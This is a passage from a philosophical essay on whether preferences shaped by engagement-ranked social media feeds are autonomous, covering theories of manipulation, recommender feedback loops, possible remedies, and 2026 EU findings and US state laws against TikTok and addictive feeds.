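People can be autonomous in one part of their lives and not in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* describes personal autonomy as a trait that people can show in any aspect of their lives. Owen lacks it for an hour most nights, but the rest of the time he does a job he chose, looks after his children and plays in a band. Dworkin's later definition, which Colburn quotes, concerns a person's capacity to reflect critically on his preferences and accept or try to change them. Owen exercises that capacity every time he deletes the app. It would be wrong to say he lacks autonomy altogether because of one desire he can't get rid of.

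Conversely, a person's preferences might each pass the tests even though he is hardly the author of his life in Raz's sense. He might take up whatever his feed offers, from sourdough to cold showers to a new political cause. He understands how he came by each enthusiasm, approves of it and could drop it at any time, but he drops each one within weeks, as soon as the next arrives. Brown makes a similar remark about a person who decides every week who she wants to become.

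The accumulation of feed-formed preferences is also a problem, because people test a preference by comparing it with other things they care about. If a man has twenty important preferences and his feed formed one of them, he has nineteen others to judge it by. If the feed formed fifteen, he has only five that it didn't form. His ability to step back and judge his own outlook could therefore shrink even if each preference would have passed the tests when it was new. Christman describes the extreme case, in which a whole life fits together because the same influence formed all of it.

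The field experiments can't show how common this is, because they measured a few attitudes over weeks or months. Researchers would have to follow many interests and opinions in the same people for years and find out where each one came from.

Martin is far from that extreme. He had firm views about work, marriage and fairness for decades before he had a smartphone, and his wife remembers how he used to go on about rents. If she reminds him, he can ask himself why he stopped.

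## Whether scale, opacity and commercial motive make a moral difference

The tests of autonomy concern the person who has a preference, but critics of engagement-ranked feeds often object to the feeds themselves, because billions of people use them, few users know how they work, and companies run them for profit.

Scale, opacity and commercial motive might each make a user's preference less her own, mean that the operator wrongs her, or harm society even if no individual has much to complain about. These problems can occur separately. A salesman who tries to frighten a widow into buying a burglar alarm acts wrongly even if she laughs at him and her preferences don't change. If a town's shops close because everyone prefers one website, the town may lose something although the website has wronged nobody. Imagining feeds that lack one of the three features helps show what each contributes.

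### A charity that hides its ranking

A heart charity runs a free video app without advertising. It tells users that it picks clips they will enjoy. It doesn't tell them that it also promotes hill walking, or that it saves its hill-walking clips for Sunday evenings, when its records suggest that a user feels low and is easily moved by the promise of a fresh start. After watching these clips, Anil, who used to drive to the corner shop, buys a pair of walking boots.

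The charity has manipulated him under the definition in Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's *Online Manipulation* (2019). The paper distinguishes manipulation from persuasion, which openly offers a person reasons or incentives, and from coercion, which leaves her only one acceptable option. Someone with a gun to her head knows why she is handing over her purse, whereas a manipulator influences a person's decision without her awareness, so she doesn't fully understand why she acted as she did.

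They consider hiddenness the only strictly necessary condition for manipulation, and the manipulator must intend the influence to be hidden. In their view, manipulators usually exploit a weakness, such as low mood or a tendency to overrate vivid examples, and a practice is more worrying the more closely it targets one person's weaknesses.

Under this definition, influence can be manipulative even when it is well intended. In one example, friends of a martini lover post articles about the calories in alcohol, knowing that he will see them and drink less. He stays sober, which he agrees is the better decision, but they have still manipulated him. If other friends openly parade martinis in front of him and he gives in, they have not manipulated him, because he knows what they are doing and can take it into account.

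This is a verdict against the charity, but it doesn't settle whether Anil's love of walking a year later is his own. Susser and colleagues locate the harm in how a person decides, and think she can be manipulated even into a choice she would have made anyway. Their shorter article, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, accepts that online manipulation can cost people money but considers the challenge to their autonomy the deeper harm. Anil suffered that harm when he decided to buy the boots. But if he learns about the Sunday evenings, is annoyed, and keeps walking because he likes the views and the company, his present preference has as good a claim to be his own as Ruth's preference for birdwatching has to be hers.

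A feed can also be opaque without anyone hiding anything. Perhaps a volunteer wrote the charity's code years ago and nobody there can explain it now. Anil would know as little as before, but nobody would be deceiving him.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that "hidden" is too vague to define manipulation. He asks whether a government that prints graphic warnings on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues reply that people can rely on ordinary assumptions, since anyone can guess that the warnings are meant to put smokers off. The influence would be hidden if the alcohol industry had bribed officials to print the warnings in the hope that smokers would take up drinking.

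On this reasoning, a feed can be open in one respect and hidden in another. Most British users now know that software tailors what they see, but hardly anyone would guess a rule about Sunday evenings. The clearest real case that Susser and colleagues discuss is similar. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on a leaked Facebook document about how advertisers could reach teenagers as young as 14 when they felt vulnerable. Susser and colleagues have no doubt that such targeting would be manipulative, but leave open whether Facebook did it, since the company denied it.

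### Manipulation in plain sight

A mother who keeps telling her son that she will die alone if he moves to Leeds isn't hiding anything, yet many people would call her manipulative. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, uses guilt trips as a counterexample to the view that manipulation must be hidden. Susser and colleagues would reply that the son knows what his mother is doing, so she has coerced him if he can't resist, and he has given in to bad reasons if he could have.

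Klenk concedes that the hidden-influence view has the important advantage of clearly separating manipulation from coercion. Anyone who rejects the view needs another way to distinguish the two. His own proposal, as set out in *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk, 2024), is that manipulation is influence that has a goal but whose method is not chosen in order to reveal reasons to the person. He first called this carelessness, but dropped the word because it suggested laziness, and many manipulators take great care.

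One of Klenk's examples, borrowed from the philosopher Moti Gorin, is a politician who gives voters good arguments only because she thinks arguments will win the election. If something else worked better, she would use that. Klenk also thinks manipulation doesn't require an intention. A website that makes it hard to cancel a subscription has the function of keeping subscribers, whatever any particular designer intended.

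### A ranker with no plan for its users

The two theories give different results in several cases, including some that Susser and colleagues take from Uber's treatment of its drivers.

| Case | Hidden influence | Indifference to reasons |
|---|---|---|
| A map mixes predicted demand for rides with current demand | Manipulative | Manipulative if the aim is only to keep drivers working |
| The app offers the next ride before the present one ends | Probably not, since drivers can see what is happening | Manipulative if the aim is only to keep drivers working |
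| A mother openly makes her son feel guilty | Not manipulative | Manipulative if she cares only whether it works |
| A feed ranks by engagement, with no plan for what users should like | Only if someone means to hide the influence | Manipulative to the extent that engagement alone explains its choices |

The last row describes the feed that led Martin to put crime first. Nobody at the company decided that he should worry about burglary, so nobody hid that aim from him. On the hidden-influence view, it is hard to find a manipulator unless the company deliberately conceals something else, such as how it takes advantage of his tiredness at bedtime. Klenk applies his theory to YouTube's "watch next" recommendations, which he describes as optimising for a goal regardless of whether a video gives the viewer a reason to watch it. The software is not designed to make Martin believe anything in particular,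 which counts in the company's favour on the hidden-influence view and against it on Klenk's.

Propagandists and engagement-ranked feeds each have something in their favour. A propagandist who fails to frighten a viewer about crime will try again, whereas a feed will probably offer something else if the viewer starts skipping clips about crime. But a propagandist may believe what he says, and might stop if the crime figures proved him wrong. Those figures make no difference to a system that only predicts engagement, unless they change what people watch.

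Klenk's theory also implies that Ruth's feed manipulated her into birdwatching if it ranked only by engagement, because whether warblers deserve anyone's attention then had no effect on what it showed her. Yet her love of birds passes the tests of autonomy better than many people's hobbies would. The politician's voters may also hold their views autonomously, since they have heard good arguments for them. Klenk's theory is therefore more useful for judging an influence, and whoever is responsible for it, than for judging the preference it produces.

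The theory may also cover too much. A supermarket that puts the milk at the back of the shop is indifferent to customers' reasons, and so perhaps is a songwriter who wants a chorus that people can't forget. Klenk accepts that keeping the category narrow enough remains a challenge. He suggests comparing the method someone chose with the one they would have chosen if they had wanted to reveal reasons. For feeds, the result would be a matter of degree, because a feed becomes less indifferent as quality scores and users' survey answers have more effect on its ranking.

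A company can be at fault without manipulating anyone. A factory owner who knows that the factory's waste is killing fish in a river and does nothing is responsible, even if he never meant to kill them. In the same way, a company that learned its ranking was making some users unreasonably fearful and did nothing could be negligent, even if nobody there had wanted that result.

The philosophers Claire Benn and Seth Lazar think the worst manipulation on social media comes from other users. Manipulative videos tend to hold the attention of the people they work on, so a feed that ranks by engagement helps their makers find an audience. If someone cuts the date from an old burglary video to pass it off as this week's, he is manipulating Martin on either theory. The platform contributes by delivering the video to the people most likely to react.

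### A company that explains every choice

Imagine a company that puts an honest label under every clip. The label under Owen's clip says that the app chose it because he watched 14 of the last 15 road-rage videos to the end, and that the company expects to show him two more advertisements if he stays. He agrees that this is probably true and watches the clip.

Nothing about this influence is hidden, so Susser and colleagues would not call it manipulation. Benn and Lazar disagree with the general claim that manipulation must be hidden, because many human weaknesses can be exploited just as well when people know about them. The influence is also still manipulation under Klenk's theory, because the clip was not chosen to show Owen reasons for watching it, even though the label gives the reason for the recommendation.

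Explanations, which Brown also recommends, would help Martin more than Owen, who already knows how his feed works. But even Martin may stop noticing the labels. Susser and colleagues compare digital technology to a pair of glasses, which people look through rather than at, and think that even experts rarely consider how an app works while using it. Machidon (2025), in *Beyond Algorethics*, criticises current regulations for mainly addressing transparency and risk assessment without requiring platforms to change designs intended to increase engagement. Under such rules, a platform could explain to Owen how its feed keeps him awake and leave the feed unchanged.

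The labelled feed still has a commercial motive. But if the company and the heart charity showed Ruth the same clips in the same order, she would have the same thoughts and the same chances to stop, so it is hard to see how the company's profit could make her love of birds any less her own. The motive would matter to the history test if she would reject the taste on learning that a company had cultivated it for money, as some people would.

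An operator's motive also helps predict what it will do next. The charity has no reason to keep Anil on the app once he is out walking, while a company that sells advertising does. The legal scholar Ryan Calo, whom Susser and colleagues discuss, thinks online influence should raise alarm when the interests of the company and the consumer diverge. They reply that this misses the harm to autonomy, which can occur even when those interests align. Both can be right, since Calo is describing when to expect bad treatment and they are explaining what is wrong with it.

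Profit can affect whether an operator wrongs its users. In *Ethics of the Attention Economy* (2021), Vikram Bhargava and Manuel Velasquez argue that companies that addict people to social media harm them in a demeaning and exploitative way, and that selling attention gives companies a strong incentive to do so. They think addictive social media raises concerns that alcohol and cigarettes do not. One difference is that Owen's viewing helps the software choose clips he will find hard to leave, whereas a cigarette doesn't adjust to its smoker. A charity with an equally addictive app would do him the same harm but wouldn't profit from his lack of control. The argument applies only to people whose use is compulsive, so it doesn't give Ruth grounds for complaint.

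Benn and Lazar doubt that companies exploit ordinary users individually. They define exploitation as taking advantage of a large imbalance in knowledge, power or resources to get terms that the other side would never accept on a more equal footing. One person's data is worth almost nothing. They compare it to a piece of a priceless jigsaw puzzle. Many other people have the same piece, and a collector must spend a fortune to put the puzzle together. Free access to an app may therefore be a fair exchange for one person's data. Users as a group are in a different position, because their combined data is extremely valuable and they have never been able to bargain over it. In return for free services, they have let companies decide almost alone how to use the knowledge and power it provides.

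In *Is the Attention Economy Noxious?* (2020), Clinton Castro and Adam Pham apply a test from the philosopher Debra Satz to the whole market for attention. The test is whether a market seriously harms individuals or society, and whether people enter it without adequate knowledge or from a position of vulnerability. They argue that the attention market raises such concerns. If so, one company with good intentions may not be able to do much about them, because Owen can open a rival's app when it shows him fewer clips.

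### A feed with one user

Priya plans to study medicine, but her uncle Victor wants her to join his firm instead. He pays a programmer to build a video app that only she will use. The app has no similar users to learn from, but Victor has known Priya all her life and knows she is afraid of debt. The app shows her one doctor after another who regrets taking out loans.

She is the app's only user, but if she changes her mind for this reason, her new preference is just as autonomous as it would be if two billion strangers joined and her own experience stayed the same. Victor has wronged her, but society has hardly any stake in the matter.

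Victor may even have wronged her more seriously than a platform wrongs most of its users. Benn and Lazar argue that manipulation is more disrespectful when it is more likely to succeed. Otherwise, they say, everyone who was unlikely to be affected by a message, and wasn't, would have nearly as strong a complaint as a person who was almost certain to be affected and was, which seems implausible. Victor expects his plan to work, whereas an advertiser who reaches a million people expects most of them to ignore the advertisement.

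An advertiser with little influence over any one voter can still change the result of an election. If 20 million voters see a message and one in a thousand switches from one party to another, those 20,000 switches change the gap between the two parties by 40,000 votes. Benn and Lazar call this stochastic manipulation. It may do little wrong to any particular voter, but it gives a few people a great deal of power over everyone else.

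The damage may not depend on whether the message works. If Martin's neighbours think an app has planted his opinions, they may stop listening to his reasons, including his good ones. Benn and Lazar add that the companies are best placed to know how well their influence works, so other people have to guess. In this case, opacity harms society even if it doesn't change anyone's preferences.

Replacing the company with a charity wouldn't solve the problem, because a charity whose app had two billion users could still decide what much of the world saw, and people who disagreed with its idea of a good life would have no vote on it. Benn and Lazar see the same difficulty in asking platforms to promote what is true or good for people, since this would give more power to companies that already have too much. They are even more reluctant to give such power to governments. They think people need legitimate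 ways to govern feeds together, but don't claim to have found them.

Scale can also affect autonomy indirectly. If everyone in Martin's town comes to rely on the same feed, he has fewer ways to check what he sees, even though his own feed hasn't changed.

### The defence of commercial feeds

Nobody forces Ruth to open her app, and she would be worse off without it. Free services are especially valuable to people with little money. These are good reasons not to treat users as victims. But choosing an app is not the same as choosing every way it may influence you, and refusing to share data may achieve little. Benn and Lazar cite an estimate that a company can build a reliable predictive model from as few as 20% of the people it covers. If that many users share everything, the company can make inferences about the others from the little that their devices inevitably reveal. Avoiding this may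 require giving up the service altogether, and many people can't do without it.

Engagement also partly tracks value, as it did for Ruth, though not for Owen. Klenk's criticism does not refute this part of the defence, since an indifferent process can have good results.

The small effects in field experiments are strong evidence against the claim that platforms control their users. Benn and Lazar accept that targeted advertising rarely changes what a particular person does. *Automated Influence and Value Collapse* also rejects what it calls the control argument, partly because of the evidence on advertising and research on how people control their attention. It locates the harm in "value collapse", the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of how people's values can narrow. Small effects do not answer the objection about elections, where a fraction of a per cent may be enough to change the result.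 They also do not excuse an operator who tried to exploit someone's weakness and failed.

Defenders can also point out that commercial editors have always shaped taste. A tabloid editor in 1985 put murders on the front page because they sold papers, and radio stations played whatever kept people listening. In 1957 Vance Packard accused advertisers of exploiting "hidden weaknesses and frailties". If a profit motive and indifference to reasons are enough to condemn a feed, they also condemn much of twentieth-century popular culture. Some critics will accept that, but those who don't must explain how feeds are different.

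Personalisation is one difference, though it isn't always objectionable. An angling magazine also selects its contents for a particular kind of reader, and matching Ruth with birds is much the same. Susser and colleagues are more concerned about the targeting of weaknesses. Television advertisements and billboards usually aim at weaknesses that almost everyone shares, while an online system can find a particular person's. Another difference is that a front page is public, so Martin's neighbour could see the same murder story and tell him it was nonsense, and a rival paper could print the burglary figures. When the clips appear only on his phone, his wife may not know there is anything to argue with.

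Continual testing weakens the comparison further. An editor who tried a different style of front page every week would learn from 52 attempts a year, whereas a platform can run many tests at once on different groups of users. No one would notice a change that adds 0.1% to viewing time, but one such change a week would add more than 5% in a year if the gains lasted and compounded.

Testing can also involve people who don't know they are taking part. In 2012 Facebook altered what more than 689,000 users saw to find out whether it affected their emotions. Newspapers that test headlines on their websites face a milder form of the same objection, so it isn't unique to new media. But readers can ask an editor why she put a murder on the front page, and she has to defend her judgement. A team that keeps whichever version wins its test may not know whether that version won by giving people something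 they value or by exploiting a weakness.

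## What deference to feed-formed preferences would require

Feed operators have to decide what to show people tomorrow, and the obvious guide is what those people want today. Friends, doctors and lawmakers also have to decide how far to defer to preferences that feeds have helped to form. A preference can be a good reason to leave someone alone even if it isn't good evidence of her welfare or a good target for a system to optimize.

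### One preference, three answers

Owen's friends shouldn't take his phone, no matter how much he regrets his road-rage clips. Martin's vote should count as much as anyone's even if burglary clips led him to put crime first, because few votes would count if each had to pass a check on where the voter's views came from. But neither point is a reason for their feeds to show them more of these clips.

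A preference can also merit one of the three kinds of deference without another. A four-year-old who spits out her medicine gives her parents good evidence that it tastes horrible, but they can still make her take it. A man whose girlfriend has just left him may ask a film service for its saddest films. His request is a reasonable target for the service, even if a comedy would do him more good.

Martin's priority is a particularly poor target for the feed because the feed helped to create it. Suppose a doctor puts a patient on strong painkillers, and a month later he asks for more. She can't treat his request as independent confirmation that her prescription was right, because the prescription may have caused the request. If she earns a fee for each prescription, she has a further reason to distrust her own judgement. A librarian who lends Martin crime books is in a different position because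 she had no part in making him want them.

A feed should still serve some of the tastes it helped to form. Ruth's feed introduced her to birdwatching, and it would be silly to stop showing her warblers. But the best evidence that the hobby suits her is the club she joined and the Saturdays she spends at the reservoir, which aren't in the app's viewing records.

### When clicks count as proof

Suppose that in January Martin's feed shows him 40 clips about crime and 60 about housing each week (the figures are invented). He clicks on 20% of the crime clips and 25% of the housing clips, 23 in total. By June he clicks on 50% of the crime clips and still 25% of the housing clips. The feed now shows him 80 clips about crime and 20 about housing each week, and he clicks on 45.

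| Weekly clicks | January's mix of clips | June's mix of clips |
|---|---|---|
| At January's click rates | 23 | 21 |
| At June's click rates | 35 | 45 |

June's mix suits Martin better than the old mix only when judged by his tastes in June, which the feed helped to form. Judged by his tastes in January, it is slightly worse. The company sees only the 23 and the 45, so the ranker appears to serve him nearly twice as well as before. The feed raised his interest in crime, and the company then records the added clicks as proof that the feed served him.

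When software keeps learning from people it also influences, it becomes hard to know whether it has learned what they like, whether they have changed, or whether it has taught them to behave in ways that raise its score, according to Ashton and Franklin's *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022). The European Commission describes a similar loop on TikTok, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026). When someone repeatedly watches or likes weight-loss videos, the Commission says, the system "interprets these interactions as positive signs of interest" and recommends more.

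A maths teacher whose pupils come to love the subject may cite their enthusiasm as proof of good teaching, which is circular in the same way. An exam that someone else sets and marks would give her independent evidence. A survey showing that users are satisfied may not provide such evidence for a feed, because the feed may have changed their answers as well as their clicks. A comparison group with a chronological feed could show whether ranking increases people's appetite for crime clips, but not whether that change is good for them. To find that out, researchers would need other measures, such as how well people sleep or whether they fear burglary more than their town's burglary rate warrants.

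Tom Everitt and colleagues propose instead to remove the system's incentive to change its users, by serving each user according to the preferences she would have had if she had never used it. Ashton and Franklin object that this ignores whether the user welcomes a change in her preferences, and for the same reason they object to penalties that keep people close to "safe shifts". Under Everitt's proposal, Ruth's feed would keep serving her as if she cared only about gardening.

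### Following what people say

A platform could rank by stated preference, giving a person's survey answers more weight than her clicks. Suppose a man says in a survey that he wants less celebrity gossip but watches it every night. If the platform removes the gossip, he can fairly object that he was answering a question, not asking anyone to hold him to the answer. This is the paternalism objection, that the platform is overruling his choices for his own good.

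Any ranking needs a rule for cases in which a user's answers and his behaviour disagree. A platform that follows his clicks favours his behaviour, so the objection that following his answers means taking sides is weaker than it looks. He does have a real grievance if the platform picks the rule without telling him or won't let him change it.

Ashton and Franklin would go further and have systems learn meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences. In their terms, Owen's clips are a guilty pleasure, since he likes them and dislikes liking them. Ruth's birds are a "righteous pleasure". A person can also dislike something, such as exercise, and either regret the dislike or be glad of it.

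They distinguish this from wanting one's tastes to change. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms and wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out. By contrast, someone with a guilty pleasure may not want to lose it. People also have preferences about *how* their tastes change. Martin might be happy for a long report on the courts to change his politics, but not for forty clips at bedtime to do so.

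A system that could predict how a recommendation would change someone could ask her permission before making it. Ashton and Franklin compare this to film classification, which warns viewers about a film's contents before they watch it. A system could also show a user a preference it has inferred, such as a liking for musicals from the 1970s, and ask whether that is right. If she said no, it could treat her recent viewing as an anomaly.

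Asking users about every recommendation would be impractical, since regular TikTok users see hundreds of videos a day. A platform could instead ask about broad directions, such as whether someone would like to become more interested in cycling over the next few months. But the forecast might be wrong, and consent based on a bad forecast means little. Carroll and colleagues' estimates were too favorable to the feed that changed simulated users most, and real people are harder to predict. Ruth's earlier self also can't fully know what it would be like to love birds.

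Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that a recommender might change people's meta-preferences and so obtain permission for the changes it causes, though they don't know how easy this would be. They cite the philosopher Richard Pettigrew for the view that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary ones. Walking past a burger bar may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy, though a serious illness might change both. This stability offers some protection against the effects of using a feed for a week, but much less against the effects of using one for five years.

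Relying on meta-preferences also risks a more intrusive paternalism. A company that knows what Owen wishes he wanted knows something more intimate than his viewing history. He may wish he loved opera and still want an hour of rubbish after a long shift. If the company fills his feed with *Tosca* at eleven at night, it has mistaken his wish to love opera for a request to watch it then.

### Controls and fresh starts

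With user-set controls, the person decides what to block, what to see more of and when to stop. This is the least paternalistic remedy, though the company still chooses which controls exist and their default settings. Existing controls are often weak, as Mozilla's test of YouTube's buttons showed. Better controls would help Owen more than Martin, who sees nothing to correct.

A control can also bind the person who set it. If Owen sets a limit in the morning that he can't lift until the next day, he may resent it that evening. But most participants who had the time-limit feature in Allcott and colleagues' experiment kept using it, and a limit people choose for themselves is quite different from one imposed by a company or government.

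Periodic resets would clear the system's record of what a person has watched. TikTok and Instagram already let users reset their recommendations. A reset treats the old record as out of date, without favouring either what people do or what they say.

A reset clears the software's stored data, though, without changing what the user has come to like. Suppose Martin's feed resets in July and offers him 50 clips about crime and 50 about housing. At June's rates, he clicks on 25 of the crime clips and about 12 of the housing clips, so the feed soon shows him more crime again. If he had spent some weeks away from the clips and his click rate for crime had dropped to 30%, he would click on only 15 crime clips, compared with about 12 on housing. A reset is therefore likely to have more effect on preferences that fade without exposure, and more still if it follows a break.

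The paternalism objection is strongest against compulsory resets. Ruth would lose the warblers in her feed every January, and a gay teenager in a hostile town might lose his only contact with people like him. An optional reset that first showed users what the system had learned, and let them keep parts of it, would avoid most of this harm, but most people who were content with what they had would not use it.

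### Earlier and later selves

Each of these remedies consults a person at a particular time, and her answers may differ before and after the feed has influenced her. Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) is about how to make decisions when one's values change. He treats the problem rather like a group decision among a person's past, present and future selves. Each self's values get a weight, and the best option has the highest weighted total.

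Suppose Ruth's feed has room for one more video. Before her hobby began, she would have valued a gardening video at 8 and a bird video at 2. Now she values them at 5 and 9. If her earlier self has weight w and her present self has the rest:

value of the gardening video = 8w + 5(1 − w)

value of the bird video = 2w + 9(1 − w)

The two are equal when w is 0.4. The feed should show her gardening if w is higher and birds if it is lower, but this arithmetic can't determine what w should be.

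The bird clips had not yet influenced Ruth's earlier self, which is a reason to favor her preferences. But she knew almost nothing about birds, and her love of gardening came from a grandmother she didn't choose. Favoring her would be an odd sort of paternalism, because the less experienced self would overrule the more experienced one. Ruth's present self knows what the hobby is like, but the feed helped shape her preferences.

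Deferring to future selves is harder still, because the feed partly determines who they will be. A system that gave them a lot of weight could score well by turning Ruth into someone who was delighted by whatever was cheapest to supply. This would be circular again, even though it would sound like concern for her future.

It seems reasonable to give the present self the final say and to treat the earlier self's preferences as evidence. A platform could show Martin what he watched three years ago next to what he watches now, and ask whether he is happy with the difference. He might be, but he would be answering with some knowledge of what had changed, which he now lacks, and nobody would have overruled him.

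### Why a state need not take preferences as given

People who oppose laws on engagement-ranked feeds can say that users evidently like the feeds. Cass Sunstein argued against this kind of reply in *Preferences and Politics* (1991), before such feeds existed. People's preferences depend partly on their options, what they know and the laws already in force, so a government that takes those preferences as given partly defers to the results of its own earlier decisions, much as a ranker does when it learns from clicks that its own rankings caused.

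Sunstein describes three kinds of cases in which a democracy may act against what people choose as consumers. Citizens may vote for something they think worthwhile, such as serious public broadcasting, even if they usually watch something lighter. People may have adapted their wants to poor or unjust circumstances. Or their choices may harm them over time, as with addiction. So a majority could, without hypocrisy, vote to limit feeds that most of them use every night.

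This removes one objection to such a law but doesn't show that the law is a good idea. Every political opinion has outside causes, so a government could dismiss its opponents' views as products of their feeds, and governments have their own interests in what people think. Sunstein's argument is safest when used to support rules that give people more choices or more time to think, and dangerous when used to support rules about which opinions they should end up with.

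### What the rules override and what they change

A rule overrides users' preferences if it denies them something they want now. It changes how preferences form if it alters what influences their later wants. The main European and American rules differ in which of these they do, and some do both.

| Rule or proposed change | Overrides what users want now | Changes how preferences form |
|---|---|---|
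| EU: explain how ranking works | No | Only if people read and use the explanation |
| EU: offer a feed without profiling | No | Only for people who choose it |
| EU: assess and reduce risks from ranking | Depends on the measure | Yes, if the measure changes the ranking |
| TikTok, February: breaks and less endless scrolling | Yes, for anyone who wants to carry on | Probably, by weakening habits |
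| TikTok, July: less public accounts for minors | Yes, for a teenager who wants an audience | Hardly |
| TikTok, November: more weight on explicit wishes | Mostly not | Yes |
| New York and California: no "addictive feed" for minors without a parent's consent | Yes, for minors who want one | Yes |

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to state in their terms the main criteria their recommender systems use. As Isola explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (2026), the largest platforms must also assess how the design of those systems contributes to serious risks, and take reasonable, proportionate and effective steps to reduce those risks.

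They must also offer a feed without profiling, but an EU official told Politico that only 0.2% of TikTok's users choose it, according to Infobae's *La Unión Europea acusó a TikTok de empujar a sus usuarios* (2026). Many of the other 99.8% surely want personalization, as TikTok could argue from this figure, but some have never heard of the option. Others may have tried it and found it dull, partly because they judged it by tastes formed on the personalized feed. A far larger share of the people in the X experiment had chosen the chronological feed, but that feed at least consists of accounts they follow.

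### The three findings against TikTok

In 2026 the European Commission issued three sets of preliminary findings against TikTok under the Act. The first, on 6 February, concerned endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and highly personalized recommendations. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (European Commission, 2026) says these features shift users' brains into "autopilot mode". It also says TikTok disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night, and that its time-management tools are too easy to dismiss. The Commission wants TikTok to introduce effective screen breaks, phase out endless scrolling and change its recommender system. In a statement to Stokel-Walker for *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (2026), TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless".

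The second set, on 24 July, concerned who can see what minors post. *EU preliminarily finds TikTok in breach of digital rules over minors’ safety* (Taştan Sevinç, 2026) reports the Commission's complaint that minors can make their accounts public and that TikTok can recommend videos by 16- and 17-year-olds to strangers. OKdiario's *La Comisión Europea señala fallos de seguridad en las cuentas de menores* reports TikTok's reply that teenagers' accounts have more than 50 privacy and safety measures on by default. This case is mainly about unwanted contact and bullying, and has little to do with how feeds form tastes.

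The third set, on 6 November, is the most relevant. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the more a user interacts with a type of content, the more of it the feed recommends, which can be harmful if the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. An unnamed official called it the first direct challenge to engagement-based recommendation, according to Világgazdaság's *Nyúlüregbe ránt a TikTok* (2026). Another official said the Commission had focused on mental health because the evidence was strongest there.

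The Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to users' explicit preferences and to stop basing recommendations on viewing time, as Qazinform's *TikTok faces EU scrutiny over harmful ‘rabbit hole’ recommendations* reports. At present, it says, viewing time can outweigh a click on "not interested". TikTok told Reuters that the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and that it gives users "direct and intuitive control", according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*.

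This remedy would suit Owen, who could reject the road-rage clips and expect his feed to leave them out even if he lingered over another one. It would do less for a woman who, after months of weight-loss videos, sincerely asks for more. She explicitly prefers the material that worries the Commission. To protect her, TikTok would have to vary her feed against her wishes, and the paternalism objection would apply in full.

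TikTok already does something of the kind with the "dispersion" models Isola describes, which are meant to avoid runs of similar videos that break no rule but may do harm through repetition. But TikTok doesn't disclose in its risk report how much repetition it allows. It also supports its rating of the remaining risk with figures on videos removed for breaking rules. As Isola points out, those figures can't show whether someone still gets a fifth permitted video on the same theme.

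None of the three cases had led to a final decision or a fine by 24 November 2026, when Infobae reported on them. TikTok can examine the evidence, reply and offer changes. If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

### State laws in the United States

New York and California passed laws in 2024 that bar platforms from giving minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. The definitions depend mainly on whether the feed selects posts using information about the user or her device, rather than on how hard it is to leave. A feed of accounts she has chosen to follow is generally allowed, even if it never ends. Unlike the Los Angeles verdict, which compensated one user for harm already done, these laws are meant to change what young people's feeds show them.

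New York's law was to take effect 180 days after the state's attorney general completed the rules, which she published in draft in September 2025. NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, challenged the California law under the First Amendment. Also in September 2025, a federal appeals court let most of it stand but blocked a requirement to hide like counts from minors by default. The judges thought that whether a personalized feed expresses anything could depend on how its algorithm works, so NetChoice couldn't argue the point for all its members at once. Google, Meta and TikTok have themselves sued to block a California law on young people's social media, according to Hindustan Times' *TikTok faces EU charges over 'rabbit hole' algorithm*.

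Both state laws override what a teenager wants only if a parent doesn't agree with her. They therefore let families decide whether a personalized feed is good for a particular child. That respects parents' knowledge of their children, but a father who is happy with what his own feed has done for him may see no reason to refuse.
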